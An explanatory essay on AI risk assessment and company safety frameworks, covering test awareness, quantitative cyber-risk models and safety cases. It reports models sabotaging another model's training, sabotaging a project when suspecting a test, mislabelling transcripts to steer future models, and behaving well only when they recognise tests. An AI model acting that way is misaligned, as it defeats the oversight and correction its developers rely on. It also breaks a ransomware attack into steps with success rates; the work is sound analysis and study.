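Parents cover electric sockets without regarding a toddler as an enemy, because a curious child will try everything within reach. *Where does adversarial pressure come from* makes a similar argument about AI. A learning system's first task is to find out what is true, so a capable one will discover any false assumption its developers rely on for safety. For example, if developers delete dangerous material from the training data, a clever model could work out what was missing from the shape of the gap. This argument is incomplete, because the AI must also have some tendency to use what it discovers, just as a locksmith who can open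 the neighbours' doors would need a motive to burgle them.

Pope's 99% may also be less reassuring over many training runs. If each of 100 runs independently had a 1% chance of producing an AI with bad values, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such AI. Developers could retrain such an AI if it misbehaved openly, but they might release it if it hid its values.

Pope and Nora Belrose later argued that gradient descent would remove a secret plan to kill people, because the same circuits could be more useful to the network for something else. Steven Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. Byrnes thinks that future AI may learn more as brains do, changing its weights while it works. Arguments based on how language models learn would not apply to such AI.

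Some later findings support Pope. When Kutasov and colleagues retrained Claude, misbehaviour fell even in quite different situations, with no sign that it adapted to the retraining. On the other side, simulations by Lynch and colleagues partly provide the demonstrations that critics wanted, because they used leading models instead of toy ones.

They also reveal a gap in Pope's main argument. Gradient descent is still not an adversary, but AI models now help to run training. In the simulations, Gemini sabotaged a change to another model's training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more wrong labels when correct ones would have changed future models. If models did this in real use, part of the training process would be working against the developer.

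### What worst-case thinking costs

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that AI systems can misbehave badly without an attacker, and that attackers can also steer them. Developers therefore have to divide their effort between the two problems. Suppose an office agent deletes the wrong files 100 times a year, at a cost of 1,000 euros each time. Asking a person to confirm each deletion might catch nine mistakes in ten and save 90,000 euros a year. An agent intent on sabotage could get around this check by overwriting the files. A reviewer who asked only whether the check would stop a determined attacker would reject it and lose the savings.

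Anyone who adopts the security mindset risks focusing too much on attacks, when accidents are often far more common. Yudkowsky accepts that shallow defences are often worth having, but some do harm. A rule that demands capitals, digits and punctuation rejects "correct horse battery staple", which is long and hard to guess, and encourages people to use "rA1nbow!" instead.

Worst-case thinking can also delay more urgent research. In a comment on Arbital's page, Christiano objected that the choice was rarely between extra work and failure. A method that withstands every imaginable adversary but makes AI 100 times as expensive to run will also fail, because nobody will use it. Christiano preferred to find approaches that could work in practice and then harden them, and guessed that this order would have suited early cryptography too.

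Software security suggests that AI developers who postpone the hard cases may find that their design can't accommodate the solution. *Security Mindset*, by a specialist with more than 20 years' experience of attacking and defending computer systems, stresses that a system has only the security features that someone designed into it.

How long developers can wait depends largely on whether they could recover from a failure. Arbital describes NASA's standards as wasteful for a word processor, whose makers can wait for a customer to complain, but recommends them for space probes, reactor controls and advanced AI. The office agent is closer to the word processor, as long as the company keeps backups that the agent cannot reach.

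## Can the risk of an AI catastrophe be given a number?

How much effort a developer should put into preventing a catastrophe depends partly on how likely one is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes a benchmark from laws in California and New York, which cover risks that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Researchers have estimated some AI risks numerically, mostly those from criminals who use AI in cyberattacks, but even for these the high and low estimates can differ by a factor of 200. The evidence is weaker still for the risk of a misaligned AI acting against its operators.

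### Bands instead of failure rates

Nuclear engineers calculate the chance of a damaged reactor core from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method does not carry over directly to AI. An analyst can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI may also fail in ways its designers never listed, and further training can change its behaviour.

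Their version therefore relies on structured judgement. Assessors trace how each of the AI's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to what the AI would need to cause them. For each path, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each typically a power of ten wide, and write down their assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

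Wide bands reflect how uncertain assessors are, but they soon become too wide to support a decision. Suppose assessors put the chance of a disaster at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, and the deaths it would cause at between 1,000 and 10,000. The expected number of deaths would then be between 0.1 and 10 a year. An authority that tolerated one death a year could not tell from this range whether the AI was acceptable.

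### A ransomware model from input to output

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, produced more specific figures. Murray and several of the co-authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to measure AI risk. The team modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, criminal gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized firms, copy their files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The model starts with the yearly loss if the gangs have no useful AI:

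loss = gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × damage per success

No register of gangs exists, so Murray and colleagues estimated their number by starting with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with rented ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size and that 80 of those attacked firms of the right size. About 40% of the 80 copy and encrypt files, and about 29% of that 40% get in through flaws in internet-facing software. That leaves roughly ten gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

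A gang's working hours suggested about 150 attempts a year, while figures on successful attacks suggested 350. They settled on 200. To succeed, an attempt has to get through nine steps that can fail, like the branches below an AND gate in an attack tree:

| Step | Chance of success if the earlier steps worked |
|---|---|
| Break in through a software flaw | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% |
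| Find the valuable files and the backups | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Gather the files | 90% |
| Control the infected machines from outside | 90% |
| Copy the files out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files and disrupt the firm | 80% |
| **All nine** | **6.4%** |

A successful attack costs about $0.8 million. Most of this is the cost of recovery, and the rest is an average ransom of $165,000, which allows for the 70% of victims who pay nothing. The yearly loss is therefore:

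10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Murray and colleagues then estimated the inputs again for gangs that have AI, using test problems from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They asked security specialists questions of the form "If an AI can solve this problem, how likely is a gang that uses it to break in?" Nine of them answered, discussed their answers and then answered again. Because this takes weeks, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security specialists and used its answers for all nine kinds of attack.

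Each answer came with a range. A computer picked one simulated specialist at random, drew a value for each input from that specialist's ranges and multiplied them. It did this 100,000 times, which gave a spread of possible losses from ransomware attacks on smaller firms:

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
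| Able to solve the hardest problems used from both collections | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely value, $103 million, is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average, so it should not be compared directly with the $102 million loss without AI, which is a product of single best guesses. When Murray and colleagues compared averages, AI increased the loss in seven of the nine kinds of attack, including this one.

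The true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows. The human specialists expected a much bigger increase from AI than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as big. The simulated specialists sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve harder problems, which makes little sense because that AI could solve the easier ones too.

### From ordinary crime to catastrophe

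The $102 million is the total loss from about 128 attacks that cost $0.8 million each, so none of them comes close to the billion-dollar mark. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to judge rare, extreme losses, and that such losses may account for much of the expected harm.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a survey on the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, so a single release can do damage around the world. When respondents considered a future in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite-level attack code, their median estimate roughly tripled. Few people took part, and they disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

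Asking people directly is also much quicker than building a model. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from different AI risks would be over five years. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on SaferAI's method, one reader guessed that direct questions would work better than modelling. According to the reply, the method's main limitation was probably its reliance on two collections of test problems, since specialists had complained that some problems had little to do with the step they were judging.

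Safety work in other fields also uses expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. But nuclear experts can draw on decades of records from similar reactors, while AI specialists must judge systems that may not exist yet.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

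The designers of the chemical tank's shutdown valve began with a tolerable frequency of accidents and worked backwards to the equipment they needed. A risk threshold for AI would similarly start from a limit on expected harm or on the probability of a loss above a certain size. Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks, for example, includes automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind does refer to additional expected harm "at severe scale", but gives no figure.

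Developers have practical reasons for this choice, since they can test what a model does before release but know much less about who will attack whom with it, or how well the victims will defend themselves. Regulators have not settled on a method either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice asks for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts disagree on what would qualify. Anterola and colleagues suggest a compromise in which risk estimates help to set the capability thresholds.

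A capability threshold doesn't account for how likely harm is, how large it would be or how much the safeguards reduce it, and it may not account for who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model online, lower if the developer vets its customers, and possibly above 1 if anyone can download the weights. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and add their own assumptions about what Anthropic's Mythos Preview would contribute. To keep the additional harm below $1 billion a year, vetting would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level with open access.

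That figure implies that open access would add about $67 billion a year in harm. However, cybercrime could cost from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that uncertainty alone could change the 1.5% to as much as 7.5% at the lowest cost or as little as 0.75% at the highest. Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative. When they tried the same method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any figure.

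The tests behind a threshold also go out of date. The best model in Murray and colleagues' study solved 55% of Cybench in 2025, but by July 2026 the top score was about 93%, too high for the benchmark to distinguish between the strongest models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a Stanford report's warning that tests meant to last for years become too easy for models within months.

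Anterola and colleagues therefore prefer a harder test, a simulated break-in to a company's network that takes 32 steps. No model completed it before 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Anterola and colleagues propose applying extra safeguards once the lower end of this range is above zero, so that the decision does not depend on one lucky attempt.

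The rule does not achieve this, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero under their formula. Whether a model triggers the safeguards then depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering them in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues want the number of attempts fixed in advance, along with the computing budget, since models get further when they can run for longer. But whoever chooses those numbers still largely decides how strict the threshold is.

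### Accidents in products

Accidents are the easiest AI risk to measure, at least once a product is in wide use. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/p rule, a self-driving fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. A fleet that drives five million miles a week could cover that distance in about a year. The result would apply only to similar roads and weather, and a major software update would weaken it.

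Figures for chatbots and office agents are harder to obtain. AI incident databases contain reports of harm but usually not how often people used the product safely, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Jackson and colleagues add that companies may report successes more readily than failures, and that it is often unclear how much the AI contributed to an incident. Even a reliable accident rate would be little help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe, because thousands of small accidents may not reveal the fault that would cause a large one.

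### Misuse by attackers who adapt

Past attacks give some idea of how often criminals strike, but attackers respond to defences, as Cox argued about terrorism. Suppose firms in the ransomware model improve their backups, which halves the success rate of the last step from 80% to 40%. The calculated loss falls by half, to $51 million. But a gang can stop encrypting files and threaten to publish the stolen data instead. The last step then drops out of the calculation, and the chance of a successful attack becomes 8%, up from 6.4% before the backups improved. The gang would probably collect smaller ransoms, so the loss might still fall, but not by the amount the model predicts. Murray and colleagues report that Clop, a well-known gang, increasingly skips encryption and relies on the threat to publish.

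Their model also leaves out improvements in defence and assumes that the gangs have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards. Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative based on Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each factor has a probability that depends on the factors before it. These can include defences, but standard versions cannot represent attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the developers' industry body, recommends regular updates to threat models for similar reasons.

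Risk estimates may become harder to update. Jackson and colleagues expect records of attacks without AI to become scarce as criminals adopt it for routine work. To measure how much AI helps attackers, researchers would then have to run experiments comparing people with and without it.

### A clean test record

Misalignment has no base rate, because no misaligned AI has yet caused a catastrophe. Developers depend mainly on tests, and drawing statistical conclusions from them assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Jackson and colleagues list models' awareness of being tested as one problem with this evidence, and Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that the problem is real.

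Suppose a developer gives a model 3,000 chances to sabotage a task and it never does. By the 3/p rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of sabotage is below 0.1%. But suppose the model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those, while it treats all real work as real. If it sabotages a fraction p of the tasks it believes to be real, its chance of sabotage in any one test is only (1 − r)p. After n clean tests, the developer can conclude only that:

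p < 3 / (n(1 − r))

For 3,000 clean tests, this gives:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper limit on sabotage in real use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 100% |

If the model then does a million real tasks, a developer who ignores the possibility that it recognises tests expects at most 1,000 cases of sabotage. If the model recognises 99% of tests, the same clean record is compatible with 100,000 cases. More tests help if the model fails to recognise some of them, but the developer usually doesn't know what share of them it recognises. A new model with a cleaner record than the last one may be safer, or it may just be better at recognising tests.

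The same problem appears if the developer starts out suspecting the model. Say there is a 1% chance that the model is a saboteur that would spoil one real task in 1,000. If a saboteur can't recognise tests, it has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000, so a clean record reduces the suspicion from 1% to about 0.05%. If it recognises every test, it will pass them all, as an honest model would, so the suspicion should stay at 1% however many tests the developer runs.

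Real models are less consistent than this. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, sabotaged its colleagues' project in some runs where it had mentioned that it might be in a test. Developers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks, or monitor the model after release. Monitoring gives a better sample of behaviour, but it comes too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

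Safety engineers would not rely on a clean record alone. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rest on developers having found no problems just before release. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI developers cannot yet fully copy this approach because they do not know which training decisions reliably produce an aligned model.

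### Are rough numbers better than none?

One argument for numbers is that comparisons can be sound even when the totals are unreliable. Nobody knows whether there are 1 or 40 ransomware gangs of the kind that Murray and colleagues describe, but the number affects the estimate for every safeguard equally. If one safeguard halves the gangs' chance of breaking in and another reduces their chance of copying files by a tenth, the first prevents more harm either way, unless the gangs adapt to it more easily. Jackson and colleagues want models partly for such comparisons, to show which safeguards and tests to fund first.

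Numbers also make it easier to hold companies to their promises, because outsiders can check a figure more easily than a claim that a model doesn't give criminals "meaningful" help, which a company can argue about indefinitely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies, urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Murray and colleagues add that published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. Someone who believes there are 40 gangs can put that number into the formula and get a loss of about $410 million.

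The main danger is false precision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against settling too early on simplified scores when one risk may involve many interacting scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage, but a reader may remember only the "$102 million".

Khlaaf's objection is more basic. Engineers assess a machine for particular operating conditions, but a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that Khlaaf considers its overall risk intractable to evaluate. Khlaaf proposes defining the conditions in which an AI should work and assessing the risk within them. This would suit a model that reads X-rays in a hospital, but it is less useful against criminals because they will not keep to those conditions.

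A company could also exploit the uncertainty. If the law limited expected losses from ransomware attacks on smaller firms to $1 billion a year, a developer could quote the most likely figure, $103 million, and pass. A critic could quote the 95th percentile of the same calculation, $1.75 billion, and conclude that the model should not be on sale. Legislators who want a risk threshold would therefore have to specify which figure in the range to use and who chooses the experts.

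## Do AI companies' safety frameworks amount to safety engineering?

For now, AI companies largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They do so in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that tie safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of their most advanced models. California now requires large developers to publish one. Compared with the process for making an aircraft's autopilot safe, the frameworks do fairly well on testing and monitoring. They do worst at stating how much risk society tolerates, as an engineer would.

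### How engineers make an autopilot safe

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the traditional process into eight steps:

1. Engineers describe the environment in which the autopilot will work, including the aircraft, the weather, the pilots and how often each sensor fails.
2. They write system requirements, which state what the autopilot should achieve, such as keeping the aircraft close to a chosen altitude.
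3. They analyse hazards, looking for circumstances in which the autopilot could lead to harm.
4. They write safety requirements, which limit what the autopilot may do and how often it may fail. A typical one is that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. They check that these requirements deal with every hazard, including any that the remedies introduce. A system that puts out fires among the electronics, for example, can itself go wrong.
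6. They specify how the autopilot will work.
7. They build it and verify that it meets the safety requirements.
8. They write a safety case that brings the evidence together, so that somebody can decide whether the aircraft may carry passengers.

The aircraft industry has mastered step 7, though its methods are slow and expensive. The 737 MAX went wrong at step 5.

AI makes nearly all of these steps harder. Khlaaf points out that a neural network's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers therefore struggle to specify its behaviour (step 6) or verify it (step 7). Steps 1 to 5 are also difficult for a general-purpose model, because its developer does not know where customers will use it.

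### What the companies promise

The frameworks start from capabilities. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the second if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon of this kind. The third covers models that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. The fourth covers AI that can replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

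Anthropic thinks that at each threshold a developer should make "a strong argument" that the danger is under control. It also publishes Risk Reports, which weigh its models' risks against their benefits, and aims to have outside experts review the reports.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The latest version, 3.1, adds lower levels that trigger an assessment earlier. According to the summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 also strengthens security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, reports that an internal body must approve a safety case before Google DeepMind can release a model widely.

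OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become the first model to reach a Critical threshold. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

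The table sets these policies, and the documents that go with them, beside the eight steps.

| Step | Nearest counterpart at the AI companies |
|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Known for training and internal use, mostly open for public release |
| 2. System requirements | Documents such as the constitution in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Lists of dangerous capabilities and of ways they could lead to catastrophe |
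| 4. Safety requirements | Safeguards for each threshold, without permitted failure rates |
| 5. Checking the requirements | Internal reviews and some outside ones |
| 6. System specification | Possible for the surrounding software, but not for what the model has learned |
| 7. Verification | Capability tests, attempts to break the safeguards, monitoring |
| 8. Safety case | Required at Google DeepMind, similar to Anthropic's "strong argument", a long-term goal at OpenAI |

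The table would have had more gaps in 2024, when Bloomfield and Rushby found that no company framework they examined discussed safety requirements or how to design a system around an unreliable part. They made an exception for "Guaranteed Safe AI", a research proposal that aims at mathematical guarantees, but it covered only steps 1, 4 and 7.

### An aligned system can still do harm

Khlaaf wrote the paper in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published its first framework, and posted it to a research archive in 2026. The paper argues that AI researchers confuse steps 2 and 4. An aligned AI does what people intend, so alignment is a system requirement. Safety also covers harm that may follow when a system does what people intend.

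Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. One system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or swerve harder than a set limit. A car that always reached its lane by cutting in front of cyclists and making them swerve harder than the limit would meet the system requirement but break the safety requirement.

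Khlaaf argues that well-meant specifications still produce hazards nobody foresaw, and that somebody has to look for them. For example, wanting a car to avoid harming cyclists doesn't reveal a blind spot beside its rear door. This responds to the objection that a fully aligned car would avoid harming cyclists because people also want that.

This criticism mostly does not apply to the current frameworks. Their weapons thresholds concern models that do exactly what a user asks. For models that might commit sabotage, Anthropic expects a developer's safety argument to draw on restricted access, code review and monitoring, as well as evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive people.

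### A model with no defined use

Khlaaf's second criticism, that nobody can properly assess a model with unlimited uses, is stronger. Khlaaf proposes a separate assessment for each application of a model, an idea taken from self-driving cars. Their makers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow.

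Developers can reply that their models have no single use to analyse. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and would leave steps 1 to 5 to whoever builds the application. For example, a hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes knows which mistakes would be dangerous, but it might need the developer to say how often the model invents a drug dose.

That division of labour works for the hospital, but nobody building a note-taking application will assess whether the same model could help a terrorist. Only the developer can assess this for all users, and for that purpose a list of dangerous capabilities is a reasonable substitute for an approved domain.

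The reply doesn't work for training and internal use, because there the developer also operates the system and knows which computers, tools and staff are involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) begins to use this knowledge by describing separate protections for three settings. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated computing environments (sandboxes). During internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. On public release, it adds protection against misuse. These settings are still much broader than a motorway in clear weather, but they are a start on step 1.

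### Safe AI or safe use of AI

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that developers draw the system boundary too tightly around the model. As AI takes over more of a system's work, engineers tend to move from the "safe use of AI" to trying to build "safe AI". Bloomfield and Rushby want to reverse that shift. They consider aligning an opaque model intractable, and their earlier paper compared relying on adjustments to the model itself to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They would instead treat the model as an untrusted component that something outside it must check.

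AI companies have moved towards their critics by adding checks on their models. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to screen conversations for help with weapons, and OpenAI monitors models during training. However, many of these checkers are also AI models. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for checkers that differ from the system they check and are demonstrably more reliable, and a second copy of Claude meets neither condition. In a simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled transcripts when correct labels would have changed future models.

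The boundary should also include people and the service as a whole. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update crashed millions of computers in 2024. An AI company could also do widespread damage with a bad update to a harmless model. Bloomfield and Rushby also want to address slower harms from AI that is only "fairly good", such as unemployment, badly done work and so much mediocre information that people come to mistrust institutions. The frameworks mostly leave these harms out.

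The companies' best defence is that the worst cases deserve priority, since a society can recover from a large volume of mediocre essays but perhaps not from an engineered pandemic. Anthropic adds that it deals with other harms in separate policies. Bloomfield and Rushby call the focus on existential risk a distraction, partly because they think current technology is a long way from real intelligence. That reason is much weaker now, because less than a year after they wrote, OpenAI had a model that could break into many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

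Their other reason still holds. If a threat could end civilisation, even a small probability calls for far more confidence in the safeguards than a few tests and some extra training can provide. But this is a reason to seek better evidence about catastrophic risks rather than ignore them.

### How far the word "safety" has stretched

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "safety". In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the AIES conference on AI and ethics, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrow the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep, the gradual widening of what words for harm mean. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child, but now also covers adults at work and single or unintended acts.

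Their conceptual analysis compares how governments, institutes and researchers write about AI with a baseline from safety science, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. They find that "safety" has expanded to cover new kinds of harm, such as discrimination and existential risk, and milder harm, such as low mood after too much social media. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the word now covered "pretty much all values under the sun".

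Fearnley and Habli chose examples rather than counting uses across a body of texts, so their evidence shows that the wider meanings exist but not how common they are or how quickly they spread. Existential risk also fits awkwardly among the new kinds of harm, because death is the oldest concern of safety engineering. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk includes the loss of human control over the future, which is not a physical injury.

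They don't say whether widening the meaning of "safety" is good or bad overall. A wider meaning encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm, and it may improve safety cases by making their authors state which harms they have considered. But the companies' frameworks use a narrow meaning. Anthropic's covers only the most severe harms, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Someone who hears that a model has passed a company's "safety" framework could easily assume it is unlikely to harm a depressed teenager, which the framework was not meant to show.

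### Security under another name?

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that "safety" is simply the wrong word for what the frameworks do. Singhal, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, uses Guide 51's definition of safety and a standard definition of computer security as the enforcement of a policy. Such a policy divides a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and a breach is any entry into an unauthorised state. On this basis safety and security differ in three ways:

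| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The risk that society tolerates | A policy that the system's owner writes |
| Scope | The whole system, including its users | A boundary, often around one component |
| End state | Remaining risk that society accepts | None against an attacker who adapts, so the owner decides when to stop |

Singhal puts the frameworks in the right-hand column on all three counts. The company writes the thresholds, applies them to the model and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. The "conscience fallacy" in the paper's title is the belief that a system is safe because its developer has trained good judgement into the model. A model has only the information it receives, so if someone asks how to clear a building's ventilation ducts, it can't check whether the person is a plumber.

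The argument about scope would also exclude the protection systems in nuclear plants, which keep pressure and temperature within set limits. Engineers regard these systems as safety equipment, although each enforces a boundary around one part of the plant, because the limits are based on an analysis of how people could get hurt. AI companies do some of this too when they choose thresholds by asking which AI abilities could lead to mass deaths.

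Anthropic's wording supports Singhal on the end state. The company expects to keep meeting its standard on known weapons but offers no guarantee, because attackers are "continually adaptive". Wear in an airliner's engine does not adapt in this way. One would expect this mixture of safety and security from the criteria of intent and direction. Safeguards against a would-be poisoner are security by intent, because they have to withstand an adversary, and safety by direction, because they protect the public.

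Singhal accepts that restricting a model can reduce real danger, but does not settle how well the frameworks work. Singhal's main practical proposal is that incident reports should record who made the relevant decisions as well as what the model did. For instance, if a model breaks out of a sandbox, investigators should find out who configured the sandbox and who approved the test.

### Safety cases move into training

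Researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier models in 2024, and Britain's AI Security Institute has since published sketches of them. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover a model from its design until it goes out of service, instead of concentrating on its release. They also found weaknesses in the sketches' reasoning. In one sketch, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. An engineer would expect an explanation of why failing to find an attack in tests means that there isn't one.

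Their own outline for weapons risks starts much earlier, with what the model learned about weapons from its training data. Developers would then ask how far later training suppresses that knowledge, and then which safeguards deal with what remains. Someone would have to accept responsibility for any remaining risk.

The companies have started to address the complaint about timing. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened the safeguards on its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and to early signs of Astra's abilities. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model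 learns from rewards for completing tasks.

Some of the guidelines would be familiar to a reactor operator. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), describes the main ones:

- A colleague outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissent, looking for holes in it, and the team has to respond.
- Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run.
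- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- After a serious incident, OpenAI publishes what it found and what it will change.

OpenAI's safety process goes well beyond testing a finished model, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Aviation requires the people who verify a system to be more independent of those who build it as the stakes rise. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

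Anthropic warns that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so reviewers will have to consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence. Aircraft engineers have never faced this difficulty, because autopilots don't help to write their own test reports.

### Tolerable to whom?

The least answered criticism of the frameworks is that nobody outside the companies has said what risk is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby raised this in 2024, and it is the strongest part of Singhal's case. Google DeepMind (2025) now promises "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how the company meets new laws, has a section on deciding whether to accept a risk. But in both cases the company decides what is acceptable, whereas the designers of the chemical tank's shutdown valve worked to a limit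 of one burst tank in 20,000 years that society had set.

Singhal considers the objection that frameworks already assess deployment risks and assign responsibility for them. Singhal replies that the company still decides which risks to count, where to set the thresholds and whether its own safeguards are good enough.

Feakins and colleagues recommend a rule from British safety law that doesn't require an exact figure. Risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The rule is useful where the possible loss is practically unlimited, because any nonzero probability of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, which would rule out every activity. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Under the British rule, OpenAI would have to explain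 why adding another 20% would be grossly disproportionate to the danger it removed.

Anthropic has moved in the other direction. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first framework defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed it to pause if it could not put them in place. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

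The argument can be correct. Suppose a careful company adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and each of four rivals adds 10 in 10,000, for a total of about 41 in 10,000. If the careful company stops and its rivals don't change, the total falls to 40. But if its absence makes each rival 5% more dangerous, perhaps because nobody is left to set an example, the total rises to 42.

But a company adding 9 in 10,000 could make much the same argument. The conclusion also depends on a forecast about competitors by a firm that profits from continuing to compete. An aircraft maker can't get a design certified by showing that other manufacturers' aircraft are worse. Anthropic itself thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

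## How do safety engineers and security specialists work differently on AI?

An airliner can't carry passengers until an outside regulator has accepted the evidence that it is safe, and Anthropic recommends something similar for AI. Software companies usually release a product first and fix security flaws as people find them. AI developers have borrowed from both traditions, and the borrowed practices sometimes conflict.

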